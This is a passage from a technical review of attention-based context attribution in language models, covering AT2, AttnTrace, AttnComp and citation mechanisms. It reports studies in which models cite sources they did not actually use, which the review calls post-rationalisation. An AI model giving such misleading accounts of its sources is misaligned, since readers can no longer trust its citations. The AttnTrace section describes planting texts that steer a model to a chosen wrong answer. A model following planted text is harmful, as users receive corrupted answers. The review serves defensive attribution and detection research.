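Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, looked for a way to avoid those runs. Their method, AT2, first measures how much attention each head $h$ gives to a source $s$. The formula is the same as for query-focused heads, except that the attention comes from the tokens of the generated statement instead of the question. AT2 then multiplies this attention, $a_h(s)$, by a learned coefficient $\theta_h$ for the head and adds up the results:

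$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h \, a_h(s)$$

The plain average is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. A small example shows how much they can matter:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in head A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Attention in head B | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Plain average | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| Coefficients of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.545 | 0.17 |

Source 2 scores highest under the plain average, but source 1 scores highest under the weighted sum. If head B attends to headings regardless of the question, its large weights distort the average. Ablations can correct this, since removing the sources to which B gives the most weight will rarely change the answer.

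AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples, each with 32 random ablations. In each ablation, each context token has a 50% chance of being hidden from all the attention heads. Training starts with equal coefficients and adjusts them to increase the correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects of the ablations. For Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 learns only 1,024 coefficients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries (CNN DailyMail) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), with 400 examples from each. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite's approach with many ablations per answer. It beat the plain average and a gradient method on both measures, and the plain average again did poorly in Phi. The gradient result may depend on which quantity the gradient is taken of, because *The Attribution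 Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that gradients of a token's raw score, probability and log-probability gave rankings that correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62.

In one example, the question is about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. Phi's answer adds that he made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly those numbers in the match report, while two other heads attend to unrelated words. The plain average gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. *RCStat* (2025) has a milder example, in which the best head in a layer attended sharply to the right number, while the average over the layer also highlighted several unrelated tokens.

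The learned coefficients may explain the difference between the two models. In Phi, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, but in Llama they are spread more evenly. Equal coefficients may therefore be a better approximation for Llama than for Phi.

AT2 also worked on data unlike its training data. Coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, did about as well as those learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were whole sentences.

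AT2 attributes a new answer in less than half the time of one run of the model, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. It often has to, because fast implementations of attention never store them. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, the same as using ContextCite with 32 runs on each of 2,000 answers. For a few hundred answers, ContextCite needs less computation in total.

AT2 needs access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own coefficients. Because it adds up separate scores, it can't represent two sources that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention that attention weights can't separate the evidence for the word a model outputs from the evidence for a likely alternative. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both words, and the weights are the same whichever one it then outputs.

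### Tracing an answer to the model's own thoughts

Some language models write out long thoughts before they answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to trace the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to sentences and tokens in its thoughts and in any supplied text. They tested it on opinion questions about world affairs and on questions that require some calculation based on a paragraph. AT2 again beat the plain average and gradients, including when its coefficients came from a different set of reasoning problems.

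In one example, the model answers that religious freedom for minorities is very important because it fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 highlights where the same phrase occurs in the model's thoughts. This is an easy case because the answer nearly copies the thoughts.

These scores describe only the last stage of the process. The thoughts stay fixed while the sources are removed, so a passage that shaped the thoughts can get a low score if the thoughts already repeat the information used in the answer. To find that passage, a researcher would also have to trace the thoughts to their sources.

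### Repeated evidence and AttnTrace

Averaging attention weights works less well when several passages lead to the same answer. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this dispersion in *AttnTrace*. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, softmax gives them identical weights, so none can have a weight above $1/m$. The researchers proved a similar limit for nearly identical keys, and found that the largest weight on such tokens fell as they added more passages with the same message.

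This can change the ranking when heads are averaged, but not within a single head, where the repeated passages still get more attention than the others. Suppose head A gives a relevant passage a weight of 0.9, and head B gives an irrelevant one 0.3. The averages are 0.45 and 0.15, so the relevant passage ranks first. With five copies of the relevant passage, each gets at most 0.2 from head A and averages at most 0.1, which ranks below the irrelevant passage.

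AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. A typical subset contains two of the five copies. Each copy can then get almost 0.5 from head A and average about 0.25, so it ranks first again. AttnTrace also scores a passage by its five most attended tokens instead of all of them. These are often full stops, and Wang and colleagues suspect that full stops collect information about the sentence.

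They tested the method by planting texts that led Llama-3.1-8B to give a particular wrong answer, then tracing the answer back. In the first three datasets, they inserted the same text five times into documents that averaged 10,000 to 18,000 words. In the other three, they added five false passages to the material available for retrieval. The table gives the share of each method's top five passages that contained planted text, and the time per answer on two of the datasets.

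| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds (MuSiQue / HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.1 / 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.6 / 1.5 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 192 / 27 |
| Using one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 4.2 / 2.1 |
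| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 411 / 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 404 / 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 21.7 / 8.1 |

TracLLM, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, searches the context in stages and combines several kinds of ablation. AttnTrace matched or beat it on every dataset in a fraction of the time. On long documents, the much simpler method of running the model with one passage at a time was nearly as accurate as AttnTrace and about five times faster, but it can fail when an answer needs two passages together. In two settings where a pair of planted texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace found 98% or 99% of the texts, and TracLLM found 98% in one setting and 91% in the other.

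AT2 beat the plain average on the long documents but did worse on the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to dispersion and to useful heads varying by task. Dispersion can't explain the difference between the two groups of datasets, because both had five planted texts. Variation between tasks is a more likely reason, but it conflicts with AT2's good results after training on general data. The model may also have used only one or two of the false passages. The test counts all five as responsible, so it would penalise a method that correctly gave the unused ones low scores.

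AttnTrace needs attention weights, which companies don't release for closed models. Wang and colleagues therefore ran Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt and the other model's answer, and used Llama's attention weights instead. With three planted texts per question, this method found 92% of the planted texts behind GPT-5's answers on MuSiQue and 97% on NQ. When Llama wrote the answers itself, the method found 93% and 97%.

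Being able to trace GPT-5's answers with Llama's attention weights is convenient for users, but it weakens the case that the test measures faithfulness, because those weights played no part in GPT-5's computation. They can find the text that would lead a language model to a given answer, and a planted text is an unusually clear case. Ordinary documents may contain several plausible sources for a statement, and two models could rely on different ones.

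### Discarding documents before the answer

Attention can also help shorten a prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to choose a few passages and had the model answer again from those alone, which improved its answers on HotpotQA. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) selects passages before the model's first answer, so it uses attention from the question rather than the answer.

Their compressor consists of the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and an attention layer built from 16 heads of the next layer. It ranks the retrieved documents by the attention they receive and keeps the highest-ranked ones until the kept attention reaches 95% of the total. An instruction at the start of the prompt counts towards this total and can act as an attention sink when no document is relevant. The number of documents kept therefore varies, from none to 23 in their tests.

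Luo and colleagues trained only the added layer, using 8,000 questions with automatically produced labels for relevant documents. A document counted as relevant if the untrained compressor kept it in several different orderings and a language model could answer correctly from the kept documents. The labels are therefore judgements of relevance and do not measure each document's effect on the answer.

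With 100 retrieved documents per question, accuracy across five datasets averaged 42.3% without compression. AttnComp raised it to 44.2% while shortening the text 17-fold and halving the total time. Keeping only the search engine's top five documents left a similar amount of text but lowered accuracy to 39.6%. Even before training, AttnComp matched the uncompressed accuracy at the same 17-fold compression, so the chosen attention heads already contained most of the useful information.

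The choice of layer mattered much more before training than after. An untrained compressor had an accuracy of 41% with 15 layers, but 12% to 26% with 7, 23 or 31. After training, all of these versions reached 42% to 44%. Information about relevance was evidently present throughout the network, but the original attention weights revealed it only near the middle.

AttnComp did not help on every dataset. On Natural Questions, its accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 53.9% using the full set of documents and 54.8% using the search engine's top five. Luo and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The compressor needs access to its own model's attention weights, but a different model can write the answer. Good accuracy shows that the kept documents were sufficient, but it does not show that the answering model used each of them.

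Selecting whole documents instead of summarising them keeps the original text available to check. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that when a model answered from generated summaries, an automatic checker gave its citations a precision of 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original text. When the model answered from selected sentences, precision against the original text was 0.49. These figures measure whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer, and part of the gap may come from the checker failing to match summaries to their sources.

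### Choosing heads by replacing the evidence

A labelled set of questions can replace AT2's thousands of ablations. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MULTATTNATTRIB*, used 90 questions about long documents with text and images, each with known evidence, to choose eight attention heads. They ran the model once on the original document and once with the evidence replaced by text or an image from another document. The replacement has the same size and position, so a head that always attends to that position gets no credit. Leaving out a penalty for heads that spread their attention widely, the score is

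$$\text{effect}(h) = \bar{a}_h(\text{evidence}) - \bar{a}_h(\text{replacement})$$

where $\bar{a}_h$ is the average attention from the question and answer to that position.

To trace a new answer, the method averages attention across the eight heads in a single run to score every image and every 144-token stretch of text. It cites those that score above thresholds set with the same 90 questions. The table gives F1 scores on 608 other questions for Qwen3-VL, which has 1,536 heads.

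| Method | Evidence in text | Evidence in images | Evidence in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its sources | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| MAVIS (numbered paragraphs and figures to cite) | 0.764 | 0.601 | 0.544 |
| TracLLM | 0.712 | 0.373 | 0.541 |
| Eight heads with the most attention to evidence | 0.595 | 0.712 | 0.521 |
| Eight heads chosen by replacing evidence | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |

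Replacing the evidence improved the choice of heads for images but made no difference for text. The best heads for images were also in deeper layers than the best heads for text, and one of the top text heads was the worst of all for images. Choosing heads from text questions alone could therefore produce a poor heat map for an image.

The method's weakest results were on text, where two other methods clearly beat it. It was also slightly worse than asking the model for its sources on text in Mistral-Small and on images in InternVL. It took 2.2 seconds, compared with 15.7 for asking Qwen3-VL. It also needed little data, since using 30 questions instead of 90 changed the F1 scores by at most 0.013. It requires the model's internal weights, so it can't run on closed models.

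Tran and colleagues describe their selection as causal, but they test only part of the causal path. They change the evidence and measure the change in attention, which shows that a head responds to the content it attends to. They don't measure whether the answer depends on that head. Their test also scores the method against the evidence that another model used to write each question, so a high F1 score shows that the method finds supporting evidence, but not that the model relied on it.

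### Image regions during reasoning

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies AT2's design to models that reason about images. The method divides an image into regions that roughly match objects or blocks of text, and learns one coefficient per attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 random maskings each. It scores the regions after every step as the model writes its reasoning. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

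The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B. AttnLRP and TAM are slower methods that use more of the model's internal computation.

| Method | LDS | Drop after removing five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
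| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores have an LDS of 0.31, probably because they are all positive. The plain average is only slightly better, so an LDS of 0.40 would be easy to misread without the random baseline. The learned coefficients do about as well as the best slow methods and add almost no time.

The coefficients transferred less well between tasks than AT2's did in its own tests. Coefficients trained on one kind of task had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on that task, but 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Even 0.53 is well above the plain average's LDS. Training on a mixture of all five tasks restored the full performance.

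A more serious weakness is that the maps are less reliable when the model makes a mistake, which is when a user would most want to investigate its answer. Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients only on examples with correct final answers. When the model was heading for a wrong answer, the predicted effects began to match the actual ones less well about a fifth of the way through its reasoning. The researchers suggest using this decline as an early warning, but measuring it requires the ablations that the method is meant to avoid.

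### Attention or fitted coefficients?

Learned coefficients have an advantage over a plain average in these comparisons because they were fitted to the effects of ablations, and the tests measured how well they predict such effects. One could object that the fitting explains the answers and the attention weights contribute little.

AT2's coefficients are the same for every prompt, so it can distinguish between sentences in a new document only by their attention weights. If every head gave two sentences equal attention, AT2 would give them equal scores whatever its coefficients were. The plain average also assumes that every head matters equally, because it gives them all the same coefficient, and the masking experiments on retrieval heads contradict that assumption.

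A large coefficient, like a high retrieval score, doesn't show that a head affects the answer. If two heads always attend to the same places, coefficients of 1 and 0 predict exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, so which head affects the answer can't be determined from the data. Masking the heads with the largest coefficients would be a better test.

AT2 may also benefit from its form of ablation. During training, AT2 removes a source by blocking attention to it, and attention weights might predict the effect of blocking better than the effect of deleting the text. AttnTrace's results are a useful check because they come from planted texts instead, and AT2 beat the plain average on only half of those datasets.

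Since Llama worked as a stand-in for GPT-5, a further control could fit the same number of coefficients to the attention of a different model that reads the same prompt and answer. If that model's attention predicted the ablation effects equally well, the weights would measure which text is relevant to an answer rather than how a particular model produced it.

An AT2 score predicts that removing a sentence would make a statement less likely. The evidence for that prediction comes from the ablations in training, and the attention weights allow it to be applied to a new answer with little computation. When an answer matters, a user can check the prediction by removing the few highest-scoring sentences and running the model again.

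## Answers from memory and citations that do not show the source used

Removing a passage to see whether the answer changes gives an ambiguous result when the model can answer from memory. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Uganda, and the prompt contains the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The model assigns "Kampala" a probability of 0.98 with the document and 0.97 without it. The document fully supports the answer, but removing it lowers the log-probability by only about 0.01, so by the usual measure it had almost no influence. Some attention heads may still put most of their weight on "Kampala" in the document.

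Support, influence and attention are three different relations between a passage and a statement. Support depends only on the two texts, so a reader can check it without knowing about the model. Influence depends on what the model would have written without the passage. Attention depends on where particular heads took information from, whether or not that information affected the answer. If the answer is "Kampala" and the prompt contains the sentence "Kampala has lively night markets", a head that picks out the answer word might attend to that sentence, although the sentence neither supports the answer nor changes it.

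If removing the document has little effect on the answer, that doesn't prove the model ignored it, because the model may have answered from memory once the document was gone. One could instead edit the document to name Entebbe as Uganda's capital. If the model then answers "Entebbe", it can take the answer from the document. But this shows which source the model uses when the document and its memory disagree, and it may behave differently when they agree.

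### Citations that match the words

For fact-checking, a reader often needs only a source that supports the answer. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task in which the user highlights part of an answer and the system finds the source text that supports it. If the highlighted part is "They deserve to know what they are eating", the method first identifies "they" as consumers, then searches for support. The text it finds would be just as useful for fact-checking if the model had written the sentence from memory.

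In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. When a model instead answers from memory and then finds a document to match, they call this post-rationalisation.

One study looked for citations that do not show the source used by testing Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. The researchers took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four tokens long, and appended them to other documents. When they added a phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it made the same statement again. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

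Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation in one condition. The rate in ordinary answers could be much lower. The planted phrase may also have affected the new answer, in which case the citation did reflect some use of the source. The test does show that a few matching words, without any fact attached, can be enough to attract a citation.

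### What makes a model add a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what leads it to cite. They gave the model each single-fact question from the PopQA dataset twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After the answer, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The difference $d$ between its raw scores for these two tokens measures its tendency to cite.

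They then used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into the other and lets the rest of the network continue from there. The vector might be the output of one attention head at one position. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

If $d$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference. The reverse patch, from the irrelevant run to the relevant one, tests whether citing depends on the original vector.

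No single head controls citation. Restoring one of the important middle-layer heads typically recovered 10% to 30% of the difference, but corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the tendency to cite. Feed-forward layers also contributed. Van Dort and Heuss compare the mechanism to a series of conditions that must all hold, which would explain why it is easier to break than to trigger.

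An attention heat map can't show what the feed-forward layers contribute, and these layers also seem to matter for the answer. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) measured how much each component's output changed when the most relevant sentence was missing from the prompt. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the components that changed most included the middle and higher feed-forward layers and attention heads in the higher layers.

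In Llama, much of the signal for citing came from the name that appears in both the document and the question. The first feed-forward layer alters the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, yet swapping only its vector for "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The vector at the answer token, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, as one would expect it to be if the citation depended on where the answer came from. It still has a weak role, since van Dort and Heuss also found that earlier signals come together at the end of the answer.

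The researchers conclude that Llama relies on shallow cues, above all on matching names. Their choice of irrelevant documents weakens this conclusion. These were random sentences with the same structure, so normally only the relevant document would mention Uganda. A matching name was an almost perfect sign of relevance, and the experiment can't distinguish name matching from checking that the document answers the question. Including an irrelevant document that mentions Uganda, such as one about its climate, would separate the two. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so their results don't establish that any particular answer came from memory.

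They also changed how often the model cites by multiplying the outputs of the important components by a constant. A factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on the answers. A factor of 0.6, applied to the components on which citing depended most, removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Across all of PopQA, however, amplification increased correct citations but also slightly increased unwarranted ones. It seems to make the model cite more readily rather than improve its ability to identify its sources. If citations can appear or disappear while the answer stays the same, their presence is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

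On HotpotQA, where questions require several documents, Llama cited exactly the required documents for only 0.1% of 6,808 questions. Amplifying the same components by 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. With a factor of 1.3, the number of questions with both a correct answer and fully correct citations rose from 4 to 124. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because the model sometimes wrote "from Document 1" instead of the required format. The study covers one model of moderate size, so other models may produce citations differently, and the patching used only short questions built on a single template.

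### Heads for the document and heads for stored knowledge

Attention would be better evidence of source use if some attention heads brought in information from the prompt while others recalled what the model had learned in training. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues found this division in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025). They used AttnLRP, which traces an answer's score back through the network and assigns each component a share, called its relevance.

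To find heads that serve the context, they gave the models documents edited to contain a false answer, so a model that repeated it must have used the document. To find heads that serve stored knowledge, they asked questions without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. A head's score is the difference between its average relevance $\bar{R}_h$ in the two settings:

$$D_h = \bar{R}_h(\text{false answer, with document}) - \bar{R}_h(\text{true answer, no document})$$

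The 100 heads with the highest scores are the context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the stored-knowledge heads.

In Llama, removing 20 context heads harmed document-based answers about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by the original retrieval score. Removing stored-knowledge heads had little effect when a document was available, and made the model slightly more likely to follow a false document. However, removing context heads also harmed answers to questions without a document, probably because some of these heads process the question.

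Kahardipraja and colleagues also tested the attention weights directly. They hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and made the retrieval heads, a subset of the context heads, attend more to the title. The models then reproduced the title with recall of 87% to 97%, compared with 4% to 16% when the researchers did the same with random heads. Like the experiments that replaced heads' queries, this test showed that where a retrieval head attends affects what the model writes.

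The researchers then built a source tracker from the retrieval heads. A linear classifier uses the heads' outputs to predict whether the next token comes from the document or from memory. If it comes from the document, a weighted sum of the heads' attention maps picks out the token being copied. The table gives the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random token from the document as more likely to come from the document than a random token from memory, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns show how often each method located the right token.

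| Model | Document or memory (AUC) | Located by attention | Located by AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 84% | 96% |

Attention is nearly as accurate as AttnLRP in two of the three models and doesn't require AttnLRP's extra backward pass through the network. But the tracker weights each head by its learned importance and by how strongly its output promotes the answer token, rather than taking a plain average of the attention maps.

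Attention to the prompt can also help a model recall facts from its training. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that respond to the relation in a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One of these heads promotes soccer, tennis, football and basketball, among other words, and does much the same when the prompt names other people. None of those sports appears in the prompt, so the associations come from the model's training. A heat map that highlights "sport" correctly shows where such a head attended, but the highlighted word is not the source of the answer. In the Kampala example, attention to "Uganda" might likewise help the model recall the capital instead of reading it.

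### When the document repeats what the model knows

The source tracker learned from documents that contradict the model's knowledge. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) argue that such training mixes up the source of an answer with the way the model resolves a conflict. They built a dataset without conflicts from Wikipedia passages. They removed the name of a person or place if the model already knew it, so that the model had to recall it, and left the name in the passage otherwise.

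A linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors told the two cases apart with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the result but not most of it.

Brink and colleagues then gave the models questions they could answer from memory, together with passages that contained the answer. The classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. If the classifier is right, the model in the Kampala example probably takes its answer from the document, even though removing the document would barely change that answer. An attention map that highlights the document would then correctly show where the model got the answer, and the removal test would fail to detect this.

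The 87.1% figure comes from a classifier, however, and no independent record of the source exists to check it against. In the training data, the passage always contained the answer in one class and never in the other, so the classifier may partly detect whether the answer is present. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing known answers in unrelated passages. Accuracy fell to 0.72, which is well above chance but suggests that the mere presence of the right words causes errors fairly often.

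Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, study documents that a model may have seen in training. They run the model with and without a document in the prompt, and compare its internal vectors at the last position. For layer $\ell$, the measurement is

$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell$$

where $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then uses the values from selected layers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

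The researchers tested nine variants of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 250 short Wikipedia passages. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text. The signal mostly remained when the two groups of passages covered similar topics, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels.

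Yu and colleagues make clear that this signal cannot show where any individual answer came from. A model can answer by reading a document it has also memorised, and it can recall a similar text when the document is new. The classifier detects an average difference between two groups of documents, and having seen a document makes recall possible but not certain.

Even the labels are doubtful. The "seen" passages date from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but these models all came out in 2024, and Llama 3.1's training data runs to December 2023, so the models had probably seen many of the newer passages too. The classifier may therefore be separating older text from newer text, and matching the topics doesn't rule that out. On MIMIR, another dataset with a Wikipedia test, the AUC was at chance (0.48 to 0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in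 where the two groups came from, but one would also expect it if the main result depends on dates.

Their comparison with attention is still informative. They measured the average attention from the last position to the document in each layer and trained the same kind of classifier on it. This classifier scored 0.85 on Mistral-7B, slightly better than their own method (0.83), but did worse on Qwen2.5-14B (0.83 against 0.95) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.78 against 0.96). The amount of attention a document receives therefore varies with some property that distinguishes the two groups. This falls well short of showing that a given answer came from the document, since a classifier can learn to separate the groups whether the document receives more attention or less.

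### Attention as a warning of unsupported statements

An earlier line of work used the balance of attention to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements that the supplied text doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compute a lookback ratio for every head each time the model generates a token:

$$\text{LR}_h = \frac{\bar{\alpha}_h(\text{context})}{\bar{\alpha}_h(\text{context}) + \bar{\alpha}_h(\text{new})}$$

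Here $\bar{\alpha}_h(\text{context})$ is the head's average weight on a token of the supplied text, and $\bar{\alpha}_h(\text{new})$ is its average weight on a token of the answer so far. If these averages are 0.002 and 0.006, the ratio is 0.25. Averaging per token stops a long document from getting a high ratio just because of its length.

They computed these ratios for Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads and trained a linear classifier on them. The data were news summaries and answers to questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. When trained on one task and tested on the other, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 on summaries and 0.82 on answers. Classifiers that used the model's internal vectors did about as well. In these tests, the classifiers were given the boundaries of the supported and unsupported parts. Without the boundaries, the AUC fell to 0.66, and the classifiers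 that used internal vectors did worse, at 0.56 to 0.59.

Llama also generated eight possible continuations of a text at a time, and the classifier selected the one least likely to contain an unsupported statement. The share of correct summaries on a dataset of news articles rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

More attention to the context doesn't always mean better support. A high lookback ratio predicted a supported statement in some heads and an unsupported one in others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads in the second group keep the answer consistent with itself, which requires attending to what the model has already written. Using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, or only the 100 with the most negative, gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign. Measuring only the total share of attention on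 the supplied text would obscure the difference between the two groups.

The labels also record support, not influence, so a low hallucination score is no evidence that the model used the document.

Later tests show that Lookback Lens depends closely on the model it was trained on. Chuang and colleagues had moved their classifier from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version by fitting a linear map between the heads, with some loss of accuracy. In *LEMON* (2026), Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on five models and tested it on an unseen sixth. Its average AUC over six such tests was 0.52, close to chance, and first matching similar heads across models raised it to only 0.57. On one unsupported token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of 0.04.

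Their own detector analyses attention without relying on the order of the heads, and also uses the probabilities of the generated tokens. On unseen models, it reached an AUC of 0.69, or 0.66 without those probabilities, compared with 0.60 for a method that uses only the probabilities. Different models therefore share some of the attention pattern that accompanies unsupported statements, but the heads that show it are in different positions. *LRP4RAG* (2024) found it hard to determine which attention heads matter, so its hallucination detector uses relevance propagation instead.
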